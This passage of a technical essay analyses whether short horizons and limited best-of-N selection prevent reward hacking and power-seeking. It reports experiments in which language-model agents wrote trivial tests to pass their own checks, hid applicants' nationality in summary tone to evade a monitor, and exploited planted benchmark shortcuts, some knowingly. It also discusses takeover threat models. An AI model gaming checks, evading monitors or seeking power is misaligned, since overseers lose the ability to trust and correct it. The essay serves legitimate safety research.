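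Let $s_i$ be the state that follows directly from action $a_i$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward $r_j$ counts as utility for $a_i$, and the diagram contains the path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

The agent therefore has a control incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA, only $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ count as utility for $a_i$. Paths run from $a_i$ through $s_i$ to both, but no path to utility passes through $s_{i+1}$ or anything after it. So when a MONA agent chooses $a_i$, it can gain from controlling the state that follows directly and the two rewards for that step, but it has no control incentive on any later state or reward.

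The theorem holds no matter how hard the agent optimizes, whereas the N-fold ceiling limits selection strength and holds for any horizon.

The theorem describes an agent's incentives, but the agent's behaviour can differ from them. An agent may take the first step of a long hack by accident because that step looks good in itself. It also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer into approving of its present action. The theorem also assumes that the diagram is correct. If approval depends on later states, an arrow runs from those states to $r_i^A$, and the agent regains the control incentive.

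A shorter horizon doesn't necessarily mean less reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a path that looks better but ends with −91.

### Easy tests and hidden nationality

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in two environments where each task had two steps. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed the second step's reward back to the first.

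The first environment was the test-writing task described earlier, with ten tests per problem. The experimenters used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. They told the model to act as a "bad programmer", because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. A second model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The code's reward was mainly the share of the agent's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length.

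After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had found the hack. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it wrote functions that returned a constant. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate tests it had not written. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on the separate tests.

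In the second environment, the agent summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on its own summary. A monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the invented data, income minus expenses predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

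In five runs with each method, both agents learned to avoid the monitor almost completely. The ordinary agent still scored well above 0.4, because it had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described an English teacher more negatively than a Welsh teacher with identical finances. When the experimenters changed only the nationality, its decisions became much worse. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the change made no difference to it.

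In one experiment in this environment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the monitor rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, and that this shaped what it learned. The reward encouraged the agent to use nationality, but the tendency to disguise it seems to have come largely from the base model.

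### Was selection strength the same?

These results show that stopping later reward from reaching earlier actions can prevent a hack, but not that selection was equally strong under both methods. Farquhar and colleagues don't report the KL divergence from the starting model or match it between methods, and some details of their training algorithm are proprietary. They set the training parameters so that both methods worked.

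Limited selection strength could still explain the result. A model rarely writes the same test ten times in a row, so the hacking agent may have moved much further from its starting point than the MONA agent did. If so, a limit on KL divergence might have prevented the hack even with the full horizon.

The MONA agent improved steadily at programming and, in the loan task, reached roughly the highest score possible without using nationality, so weak training does not explain well why it didn't hack. The short horizon is the obvious candidate. Stopping an ordinary reinforcement learning run at the same KL divergence would have tested this directly.

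Farquhar and colleagues discuss KL penalties only as an alternative to MONA. They object that distance from the starting model is not directly connected to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. They also have doubts about quantilizers, because it is hard to know which fraction to keep.

### Varying the horizon in a gridworld

The clearest evidence about horizon comes from a much simpler environment. An agent on a 4×4 grid can push two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, up to a limit of 50 steps. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the intended result is one box. The hack is to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. The second box adds 1 and the extra steps subtract at most 0.5, so the hack earns more measured reward whenever there is time for it.

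The experimenters computed the agent's behaviour by value iteration, which works backwards from the end. It finds the best action in each state with one step left, then uses those values to find the best action with two steps left, and so on. Let $W_k(s)$ be the highest expected total reward from state $s$ with $k$ steps left, and let $W_0$ be zero. Then

$$W_k(s) = \max_a \left(R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[W_{k-1}(\text{next state})\right]\right),$$

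where $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward, including approval, for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

Stopping after $M$ rounds gives the best behaviour for a horizon of $M$ steps. The team varied $M$ from 1, which is MONA, to 50, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. They solved a version of the task in which the reward for a second box is −1 instead of +1, and used the value of each state under that solution as the approval, with or without random noise.

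With accurate approval, the agent with a horizon of 1 did the task as intended. As the horizon grew, hacking became more common. With noisier approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task, but even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, agents with short horizons failed.

This experiment isolates horizon better than the ones with language models, because optimization is as strong as it can be at every horizon. No base model or KL penalty constrains the agent. In each state it always takes the best action for its objective, and unless two actions tie, this choice is equally far from a random one whether $M$ is 1 or 50. Weaker selection therefore can't explain why agents with short horizons didn't hack. Safety from a hack that needs several steps doesn't require limited selection strength.

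Limited selection strength might still be enough to make best-of-N sampling safe. The experimenters never tested weak selection with a long horizon, for instance by choosing the best of five random runs. The approval was also unusually good, because it came from a solution that already did what the designers wanted.

How short the horizon has to be depends on the length of the hack. In a variant with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, depending on the setup. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. In a real task, designers won't know the length of the shortest hack, so they have to guess cautiously.

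The team repeated the comparison with a neural network trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from the team's released data, then tried replacing the exact approval with approval learned from examples.

| Training in the camera gridworld | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
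| MONA with exact approval (PPO) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned approval (PPO) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

In another PPO experiment, Farquhar and colleagues started from a policy that always hacked, and MONA training replaced the hack with the intended behaviour. This matters because an agent might avoid a hack merely by never finding it, whereas this agent already knew the hack and unlearned it once training stopped rewarding it.

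### When the scorer sees the outcome

Hacking returned in the loan task when the experimenters changed the source of approval. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, had that copy make the loan decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. The optimization was still myopic, because the agent got no credit for its own later decision. But the agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy responded to that tone. In terms of the diagram, approval now depended on a later state.

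Farquhar and colleagues place different kinds of approval on a scale from safe to unsafe. At the safe end, overseers ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. A slightly less restrictive approach is for overseers to predict how useful the action will be to the agent. Delegating that prediction is riskier. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why the forecast was high. Basing approval on simulated outcomes is riskier still. At the unsafe end, the overseer waits for the real outcome, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

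Scorers for best-of-N vary in the same way. A reviewer who reads eight proposed actions and picks the most sensible one gives approval in MONA's sense. A scorer that lets a copy of the model continue from each action and compares the final results has a horizon as long as those continuations, even though it selects only one action. People might describe both as choosing the best of eight next steps.

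The loan task also shows that the line between single-step and multi-step hacks can be blurred. Farquhar and colleagues gave the ordinary agent's summaries to a frozen model at different points in training. Early on, the frozen model did nearly as well with them as the agent itself, so the hack needed little coordination between the two steps and was close to a single-step hack. Later the agent did much better than the frozen model because it had learned to read its own hints.

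### Hacks that fit into one step

The single-step hacks that MONA leaves untouched also appeared in the test-writing environment. Some agents wrote a function that recognized each test and returned the expected answer, much like the median draft that looks up its three examples. This was a poor strategy there only because the reward penalized long code, so the scorer rather than the short horizon prevented it.

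Farquhar and colleagues still consider it progress if only single-step hacks remain. They argue that a single action gives an agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation and can't take the agent through a series of unfamiliar states that nobody knows how to judge. A single action also has smaller effects, if designers keep the steps small. Rewarding outcomes over long periods encourages agents to acquire resources and influence, whereas a single-step hack is more likely to produce something useless.

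The argument is reasonable for a short answer or a single command. It is much weaker for a business plan or a 10,000-line program, which can contain a complicated scheme even though best-of-N counts it as a single step.

### Myopic training and myopic models

Even perfectly myopic optimization need not produce a system that thinks myopically. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post, illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. But the agent may reason that its predecessor thought the same way. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, which would leave it at −9, and if it refrains, it probably has 0. It may therefore refrain, which benefits later episodes even though the agent doesn't care about them.

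A commenter on the post expects that ordinary training on individual actions would discourage such cooperation, while selecting among whole policies would encourage it. This agrees with what Krueger and colleagues found when they copied the best learners.

A model may also come to care about the distant future for its own sake. Carlsmith points out in *Scheming AIs* that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model trained to solve mathematics problems in five minutes may simply want them solved, and still want this after the five minutes are up. But training penalizes such goals whenever they reduce reward within the episode. A model that spent its five minutes writing a letter urging future mathematicians to solve the problem would score badly. Carlsmith thinks developers can train many of these goals away before the model understands its own situation. After that, a model with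 long-term goals might behave well during training to keep them.

In best-of-N sampling, a short horizon limits what selection favours but doesn't change the candidates themselves. If the base model already has long-term aims, it can pursue them in any of its drafts. A scorer that evaluates one draft at a time won't reward this, but it may not detect it either.

### Systems that care only about the current episode

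Suppose training succeeds in producing a system that cares only about its score in the current episode. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a post by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, places such a system in a wider family of systems that mainly want to do well in training and evaluation. The post considers these systems safer than ones with long-term ambitions, for three reasons. First, developers can often satisfy them with few resources. Second, separate copies have no common goal, and one copy would report another if this earned it reward. Third, they tend to misbehave openly at first, because a system that cares only about the present has little reason to wait for a better opportunity.

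The post nevertheless describes four ways in which such systems could contribute to people losing control:

- They may do work that looks good without being good. This is especially harmful in safety research, where mistakes are hard to detect.
- Their motives may change during use. If one copy adopts an ambitious goal, it could spread the goal through shared memory or messages.
- Because they are cheap to satisfy, an outsider or another AI system could also win them over by promising reward.
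- A sufficiently capable system might take control simply to make sure of its score, if this were more reliable than depending on people.

The last of these is the most direct objection to relying on a short horizon. Caring only about the current episode does not make a system safe if the episode is long enough for it to take control.

Developers can respond by making the episodes smaller. Redwood Research argues that the risk depends heavily on how large an episode the system believes it is in, since it is hard to seize power in a handful of actions. A developer could replace one assignment to advance AI in general with many narrow ones, such as making one part of training more efficient on a small budget. This would make coordination worse, as in a large bureaucracy.

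This is a good reply to the worry about takeover, and it favours best-of-N when the answers are short, since short answers are about as small as episodes get. It helps less with the other three dangers. A system can fake a small task as well as a large one, outsiders can still offer it rewards, and shared memory can carry a new goal from one small task to the next.

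## The case that the base model decides the risk, including power-seeking

Both of the limits described so far are relative to the base model. The N-fold ceiling allows a rate of harm at most N times the base model's. A short horizon gives multi-step schemes no extra credit, but the base model can still produce them. On the third view, how safe or dangerous best-of-N is therefore depends mostly on the base model.

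In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn argues that the base model decides the risk by comparing one sample with many. Suppose a prompt asks a language model to describe how a good person would carry out a task. A single sample is very unlikely to describe a takeover of the world or to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because both are rare under the base distribution. Drawing many samples and keeping the best makes both more likely. The model may then write as a biologist having the best insight of their life, as a biologist more capable than anyone alive, or as a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist.

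Commenters on the post replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other kinds of agent, in cases where the training data really are safe and the task needs only light filtering. They were never meant to be safer than the base model they sample from. This is compatible with Jermyn's point, which compares quantilizers with the base model. The commenters also expected unsafe training data to matter more than any safety lost through filtering.

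### A model that hacks one time in twenty

Suppose a coding model hacks in 5% of its attempts at a task. With the worst possible scorer, which ranks every hack above every honest attempt, best-of-16 returns a hack 56% of the time ($1-0.95^{16}$). This is within the N-fold ceiling of 80% ($16 \times 5\%$), but a ceiling that high gives little assurance of safety.

| Base model's hacking rate | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-100 |
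|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.16% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 15% | 63% |
| 5% | 19% | 56% | 99% |
| 20% | 59% | 97% | almost 100% |

While the rates are low, doubling the base rate has almost the same effect as doubling N. If the base rate is $p$, selection has to shift the distribution by at least $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to return a hack every time. That is 13.3 bits for a hack that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, but only 4.3 bits for one that occurs once in 20.

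These figures assume the worst scorer. With a test suite, hacks and honest solutions often both get full marks, and the hacking rate after selection then depends on how good the model is at the task. Suppose a weak model hacks 5% of the time, solves the problem honestly 5% of the time and otherwise fails. Best-of-16 finds at least one passing draft 81% of the time, and half of the drafts it returns in those cases are hacks, so the hacking rate rises from 5% to 41%. A stronger model might also hack 5% of the time but solve the problem honestly 75% of the time. Its hacking rate rises only to about 6%, because most of its passing drafts are honest. The base rate of hacking, N and the scorer are the same for both models, so the difference comes from how often each base model produces honest solutions.

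An average hacking rate also doesn't show how the hacks are distributed across requests. If the model always hacks on 5% of requests and never on the rest, best-of-16 leaves the rate at 5%, because either all the drafts for a request hack or none do. The rise to 56% requires a 5% chance on every request. For a given average, this even spread produces the highest rate after selection, because $1-(1-p)^N$ rises more slowly as $p$ grows.

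If the scorer reliably ranks hacks last, best-of-16 almost eliminates them, so the third view can't be that the base model alone decides the risk. But scorers make errors, and stronger selection finds more of them. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) reports this for models that control robots, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns of it for language models.

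### How often agents hack when nobody selects among runs

The third view is most worrying if base rates are high. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often seven AI agents took an optional shortcut in small machine-learning tasks. Each agent wrote a program to predict one column of a table from 50 numerical features, aiming for the highest possible score on a public test set. The experimenters planted a shortcut in each task that raised the public score but was useless on a second test set, which the agents never saw.

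In the first task, every row belonged to an entity, such as a user or a device. The number to predict was the sum of a learnable function of the features, a fixed offset for the entity and some noise. The function and the offset each accounted for about 40% of the variation. The same entities appeared in the training data and the public test, so a program could recover the offset by looking up an entity's earlier values. A program that didn't exploit this overlap could learn only the function. The hidden test contained only new entities.

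The second task had a similar flaw, but without the labels. Each row in the public test had four near-copies in the training data with the same answer, so a program could find the closest match and copy its answer. In the third task, the answers were coin flips, so an agent could expect to get more than half of them right only by fitting its program to the public answers.

Each agent attempted 180 tasks, covering three dataset sizes and two prompts. Two language models judged whether each submitted program was a hack, based partly on the hidden-test results, and agreed on 93.6% of the runs. The table averages their judgments.

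| Agent | Entity lookup | Near-copies | Coin flips | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 98% | 31% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 95% | 18% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 92% | 23% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 87% | 17% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87% | 70% | 9% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 66% | 8% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55% | 0% | 8% | 21% |

Overall, the judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Kimi's rate is low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. It hacked in 46.8% of the remaining runs. One of the two prompts told agents not to rely on leaked or duplicated data, but this reduced the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

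Ignorance doesn't explain most of the hacking. Another model found some sign of awareness in the agent's own writing in 92% of the 681 runs that both judges called hacks, though these signs included general remarks about overfitting. In 17% of the runs, the agent explicitly questioned whether its method was valid and submitted the program anyway.

This experiment did not select among finished runs, so its hacking rates are the starting point for run-level selection. GPT-5.4 hacked in about 8% of runs on the coin-flip task. Choosing the best of five runs by public score could raise this to as much as 35%. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked in 99% of runs on the entity task, so selection could add almost nothing. Even a perfect scorer choosing from 16 runs would find an honest one only about one time in eight. The 35% and one-in-eight figures are extrapolated from only 60 runs each, but they show how much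 the starting rate matters.

The rates are not quite base rates, however, because each agent worked in a feedback loop. It had instructions to edit the program, check the public score, keep the change if the score improved and undo it otherwise, until time ran out. This is a form of selection, applied to one change at a time. Prasad and colleagues compared hacking and honest runs by the same model on the same kind of task, with the same prompt and dataset size. In about 76% of the comparisons, the hacking run had recorded more changes as worth keeping. The loop may have encouraged hacking, or an agent that had found a shortcut may have had more improvements to record.

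The differences between tasks suggest that the loop was not the main cause. An agent can write an entity lookup into its first draft, whereas the coin-flip task mostly rewards repeated attempts against the public score. If the loop caused most of the hacking, the coin-flip task should have produced more of it, but it produced far less. This is only indirect evidence, because the judges counted reading the forbidden answers only if it affected the submitted program. A direct test would be to ask the same agents for a single draft without showing them any scores.

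Instructions can also change the rate considerably. In a preliminary experiment, Prasad and colleagues had Claude improve small language models for a programming benchmark. Claude cheated in none of the four runs with rules that named and banned several kinds of cheating, and in four of the five runs without those rules. The comparison is weak because runs differed in length and in the model that Claude had to improve. Still, the "base model" in best-of-N includes the prompt.

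Other tasks produce much less hacking. Bhandari and colleagues had a judge check 2,300 successful attempts at command-line tasks, some of them made with turn-level selection, and the judge found 17 hacks, or 0.7%. Their definition of hacking was narrower, covering edited tests, altered reward files and copied solutions, and nobody had planted shortcuts for the agents to find. Still, hacking rates range from below 1% to 99%, which is far more variation than N has in ordinary use. This favours the third view as an explanation of where differences in risk come from, although N determines how far selection amplifies them.

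### How many bits it takes to pick out a dangerous strategy

Best-of-16 applies at most four bits of selection. In a 2021 post listed in LessWrong's *Quantilization* index, itaibn argues against the intuition that this is too little to produce anything clever. The post compares a quantilizer that has $q = 2^{-n}$ with a perfect optimizer that can output only $n$ bits and chooses the best message it can send. According to itaibn, the two perform about equally well at any goal, apart from a constant number of extra bits.

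One half of the argument shows that the optimizer does at least as well as the quantilizer. A short program can generate a fixed list of pseudorandom samples from the base distribution. About one sample in $2^n$ belongs to the quantilizer's top fraction, so the first such sample almost certainly appears within a small multiple of $2^n$ places. The optimizer can therefore specify it with about $n$ bits, plus a constant number for the program. Best-of-N works in nearly the same way, since it takes four bits to specify the winner among 16 candidates.

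The other half shows that the quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer. It assumes that the base distribution gives every strategy with an $n$-bit description a probability of at least $2^{-(n+c)}$, where $c$ is a constant. The best of these strategies is then probable enough to fill the entire top fraction of a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-(n+c)}$, and any strategy that displaces some of it must be at least as good.

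If this is right, limited selection strength offers no more protection than restricting a superintelligent system to short messages. According to itaibn, researchers at MIRI had already considered such restrictions and found them unsatisfactory, so quantilizers should count as a failure too. A dangerous strategy may have a short description, such as a small program that searches for the most effective plan and carries it out.

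The assumption is reasonable if the base distribution consists of random bits that a computer runs as a program. Any particular $n$-bit program then comes up with probability $2^{-n}$. But even in this case, the result has little bearing on best-of-N at ordinary values of $N$. If the dangerous program is 1,000 bits long, best-of-16 raises its probability from $2^{-1000}$ to at most $2^{-996}$. And if the constant $c$ is larger than four, the second half of the argument doesn't apply to a quantilizer with four bits of selection.

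The assumption may be false for a human-like base distribution. How often people do something depends on their habits and aims, and only loosely on how short its description is. Most programmers could write a short program that deletes every file on a computer, but they hardly ever do so at work. One commenter on the post imagined people operating a robot by joystick and successfully making coffee about half the time. A quantilizer that imitates the best quarter of their attempts makes coffee reliably with two bits of selection. If the base distribution were random motor commands, the robot would mostly twitch, and getting a useful result would take an enormous amount of selection.

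We can therefore judge the risk from the number of bits only if we also know the base distribution. If a human-like model proposes a dangerous plan once in a million attempts, the plan needs about 20 bits of selection to become likely, however short its description, and best-of-16 sampling selects it at most 16 times in a million. If a model proposes the plan once in ten attempts, four bits are more than enough to make it likely.

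Language models also differ from the people whose text they learned from. In a short forum post, Carey suggests modelling them as quantilizers with a very low $q$, equal to the probability that a person would write the prompt. To see why, let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ the text that follows it. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)} \le \frac{P(y)}{P(x)},$$

so the prompt can make the text up to $1/P(x)$ times as likely as it is in human writing generally. A prompt that had a probability of one in a billion billion would raise the ceiling by about 60 bits, compared with four for best-of-16. Carey concludes that any guarantee relative to human behaviour is very weak. On this account, the largest step away from ordinary human text happens before best-of-N begins.

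In Jermyn's example of such a step, adding the words "extremely capable" to a request for a good person's plan gives access to the best human performance but also raises the odds of harm. The model might now write as a biologist whose valuable invention makes engineered pandemics easier. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can shift the base model further, and the N-fold ceiling doesn't measure any changes made before the first candidate is sampled.

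### Retargetability, with a small example

Power-seeking may need neither strong selection nor a planted shortcut, because power helps with many goals. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue that decision rules tend to seek power if they are *retargetable*, meaning that changing their goal can redirect them from one set of outcomes to another.

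Their simplest example comes from Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills them, and if they go right, they survive and can reach an apple or a cherry. Survival counts as power here because it keeps more outcomes within reach. Suppose a utility function assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the apple and the cherry in some order. Death ranks highest in only two of the six possible orders, so a maximizer survives under the other four.

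The general proof swaps the values that a utility function assigns to outcomes. If the agent prefers death under some utility function, swapping the values of death and the apple produces a function under which it prefers the apple, and swapping those of death and the cherry produces one under which it prefers the cherry. Each function that favours death therefore has two counterparts that favour survival. If survival offered 500 times as many outcomes as death, the same reasoning would give a ratio of 500 to one.

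This proof doesn't require the agent to maximize anything, as the same example shows for weaker rules. The table gives the chance of survival if the three outcomes have equal base probability.

| Rank of death in the utility function | Single random draw | Best-of-2 | Quantilizer with q = 1/2 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 67% | 44% | 33% | 0% |
| Second | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Third | 67% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
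| Average | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Best-of-2 and the quantilizer favour survival under the same four orders as the maximizer. The average chance of survival is 67% under every rule, because each outcome comes first, second and third equally often, so weaker selection doesn't reduce it. Even a single draw with no selection has this tendency, because two of the three outcomes involve survival.

Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for a range of decision rules:

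- choosing the best outcome, or the worst;
- choosing at random, with exponentially better odds for better outcomes;
- *satisficing*, or choosing at random among all outcomes above some threshold;
- drawing $k$ outcomes uniformly at random and choosing the best;
- quantilizing from a uniform base distribution.

A further theorem covers any rule that chooses based only on the expected utilities of the available options, so limiting optimization, as satisficing and quantilizing do, does not by itself remove the tendency to seek power. This looks like a serious problem for the view that best-of-N is safe because its selection strength is limited.

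### The uniform base distribution does much of the work

But the results for best-of-$k$ and quantilizers both assume a uniform base distribution, which no language model has. The theorem about expected utility doesn't cover non-uniform distributions either, because the choice then depends on each option's base probability as well as its utility.

The result of the Pac-Man example depends on the base distribution. Suppose the base model goes to the ghost 98% of the time and reaches the apple and the cherry 1% of the time each. Best-of-2 then survives at most 4% of the time, even when death has the lowest utility, so it doesn't favour survival under any of the six orders.

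With 35 or more draws, best-of-N survives more often than not if death ranks last, and with 69 or more it also does so if death ranks second. It then favours survival under four of the six orders, as the maximizer does. If survival stands for seeking power, limited selection strength protects against power-seeking while N is too small for this pattern to appear.

The theorems therefore support the third view more than they refute the first. They show that weak selection does not help if the base distribution is spread evenly over outcomes. This is consistent with Taylor's cost theorem, which bounds harm relative to the base distribution, because such a distribution already produces power-seeking behavior most of the time.

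A uniform distribution over outcomes also implies a highly competent agent, rather than one that acts at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare random behaviour to turning a steering wheel at random, and a random outcome to driving to a randomly chosen destination. The nearest equivalent among language models would be one that picks an unusual goal and pursues it effectively, which is very different from a model that mostly imitates ordinary work.

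### What a short horizon would add

The steering-wheel comparison is also relevant to horizon. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the point with another video game, Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player starts with five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose every action except down leads to death. If a scorer rates only the actions themselves and gives no two the same rating, down comes first in one-fifth of the possible rankings, so most such scorers would rank a fatal action first.

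If the scorer instead rates the screen 1,000 steps later, survival becomes an advantage. So does leaving the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it, with other rooms, items and scores. A maximizer leaves the room under most ways of rating the final screen. Turner and Tadepalli therefore think retargetability over actions is less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes, though also less useful.

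This supports the second view for a reason unrelated to selection strength, and it agrees with Farquhar and colleagues' theorem about control incentives. However, a far-sighted overseer weakens the protection, since someone who approves of actions because they will be useful later may approve of gaining money or access.

A scorer with a short horizon doesn't remove the base model's existing tendencies. Suppose a model tries to obtain unnecessary permissions in 5% of its drafts. If the scorer's ratings are unrelated to this behavior, the rate among selected drafts stays at 5% whether N is 2 or 2,000. If drafts that seek more permissions tend to score better, the rate rises with N, even though the scorer rates each draft separately. Keeping N low would then limit the increase, but a short horizon may not.

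### Theory without an experiment

The support for all this is theoretical. Turner and Tadepalli's account of Montezuma's Revenge combines proofs about simplified decision rules with less formal reasoning about trained agents. They did not measure whether selecting among a language model's sampled outputs increases power-seeking.

The same N could carry more risk as models improve, because best-of-N can't select a successful bid for power unless the base model can produce one. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to redirect, and so more prone to power-seeking. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the reward for collecting items couldn't redirect it to another room. An algorithm that can reach three more rooms may go for a sword if swords are worth more than keys, and stay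 with the key if they are not.

The counting argument is open to doubt. It shows that most rearrangements of a utility function favour power, but designers don't pick scorers at random from all those rearrangements. A test suite for a median function ranks programs by whether they return the right number, so most of the outcomes in the theorem don't affect the ranking. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions how far such theorems support the claim that AI may soon pose an existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the usefulness of power for many goals predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A model that writes eight short drafts for a user to choose from doesn't have that chance, but an agent with wide access and months to work might.

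## Whether strength and horizon can be separated when selection is repeated

An agent that works for months makes thousands of choices, and a developer can apply selection to each one. Strength and horizon are independent for a single selection, but when selection repeats within a task, a longer task also means stronger selection.

### How 8 becomes 8 to the power of 50

Suppose a task takes 50 turns and N is 8. Run-level selection picks one of eight complete runs, so it can make any given run at most eight times as likely as it would be without selection.

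Turn-level selection makes 50 choices. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probability of each action, given everything before it, and the probability of each response from the environment. Selection multiplies each action's probability by at most N and leaves the environment's responses alone, so these cancel. With $s_t$ for everything that precedes action $a_t$, $\pi$ for the base model, $\pi_N$ for the model with selection and $T$ for the number of turns,

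$$\frac{P_{\text{selected}}(\text{run})}{P_{\text{base}}(\text{run})} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_N(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)} \le N^T.$$

The average shift, measured by KL divergence, also grows, though more slowly. The KL divergence of the run is the sum of the average divergences at each turn, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Beirami and colleagues prove that this sum is at most the average number of selections times the bound for one selection. When N is 8, the bound for one selection is 1.2 nats.

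| 8 candidates, 50 turns | Run-level selection | Turn-level selection |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the model generates | 400 | 400 |
| Selections | 1 | 50 |
| Maximum density ratio | 8 (3 bits) | 8⁵⁰ (150 bits) |
| KL bound | 1.2 nats | 60 nats |

The model generates the same number of actions either way. To reach a KL bound of 60 nats with a single selection, the system would have to choose among about 4 × 10²⁶ complete runs.

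Suppose that at each of 50 turns the model is equally likely to propose either of two commands, and the selector always prefers the first. A run of only first commands has a base probability of $2^{-50}$, or about one in 10¹⁵. With run-level selection, its probability stays below one in 10¹⁴. With turn-level selection, the preferred command is among the eight candidates 99.6% of the time at each turn, so the probability of the whole run is 82%.

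The density ratio in this case is just under 2⁵⁰, far below the ceiling of 8⁵⁰, because selection can at most double the probability of a command that starts at one half. The ratio gets close to 8⁵⁰ only if all 50 actions in a run are rare, and such a run usually stays improbable after selection. If each action has a base probability of 10%, turn-level selection raises the probability of the run from 10⁻⁵⁰ to about 6 × 10⁻¹³.

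Short schemes are a more realistic worry than long ones. Suppose a hack takes three actions, each with a base probability of 10%, so the model carries it out once in a thousand runs. Best-of-8 over complete runs raises the hack's probability to at most 0.8%. Best-of-8 at each turn raises it to 18% if the selector prefers all three actions.

Selection can also repeat within a single answer. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that writes an answer in blocks of 16 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), choosing each block from K candidates. On a dataset of conversations, the upper bound on KL divergence rose from 2.9 nats with two candidates per block to 27.7 with sixteen. These figures imply about 15 blocks per answer. Best-of-N over whole answers would need about three trillion draws to reach a bound of 27.7 nats. LawrenceC's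 argument that nobody selects as hard as reinforcement learning does therefore applies to whole answers, but not necessarily to answers selected in pieces.

When selection is applied to whole runs instead of single turns, longer runs weaken the selection per turn. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses sequences of independent symbols whose rewards add up. To raise the average reward per symbol by a fixed amount, best-of-N over whole sequences needs exponentially more samples as length grows. If each symbol is selected separately, the number of candidates needed per symbol does not depend on length. Best-of-8 over whole runs provides three bits of selection, which averages 0.06 bits per turn in a 50-turn run.

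Repetition also magnifies small errors in the scorer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows this with strings of the letters a, b and c. The aim is to sample evenly from the strings without a c, but the scorer overrates any partial string whose last letter is a. If it overrates them by 10%, sampling each letter in proportion to its score gives 52.4% a's instead of 50%. The excess is hard to notice in a string of 100 letters. In a string of 10,000, the expected number of a's is 5,238, which a fair sampler would almost never produce. The paper's algorithm reduces this problem by sometimes going back and erasing letters, but an agent can't take back an email it has already sent.

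### Two games and a share trader

Taylor noticed the problem in quantilizers, which have the same ceiling as best-of-N for a single choice. Suppose an agent plays two independent games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as utility. The base distribution is uniform. A quantilizer with $q$ = 1/8 can treat the two games as one decision or as two.

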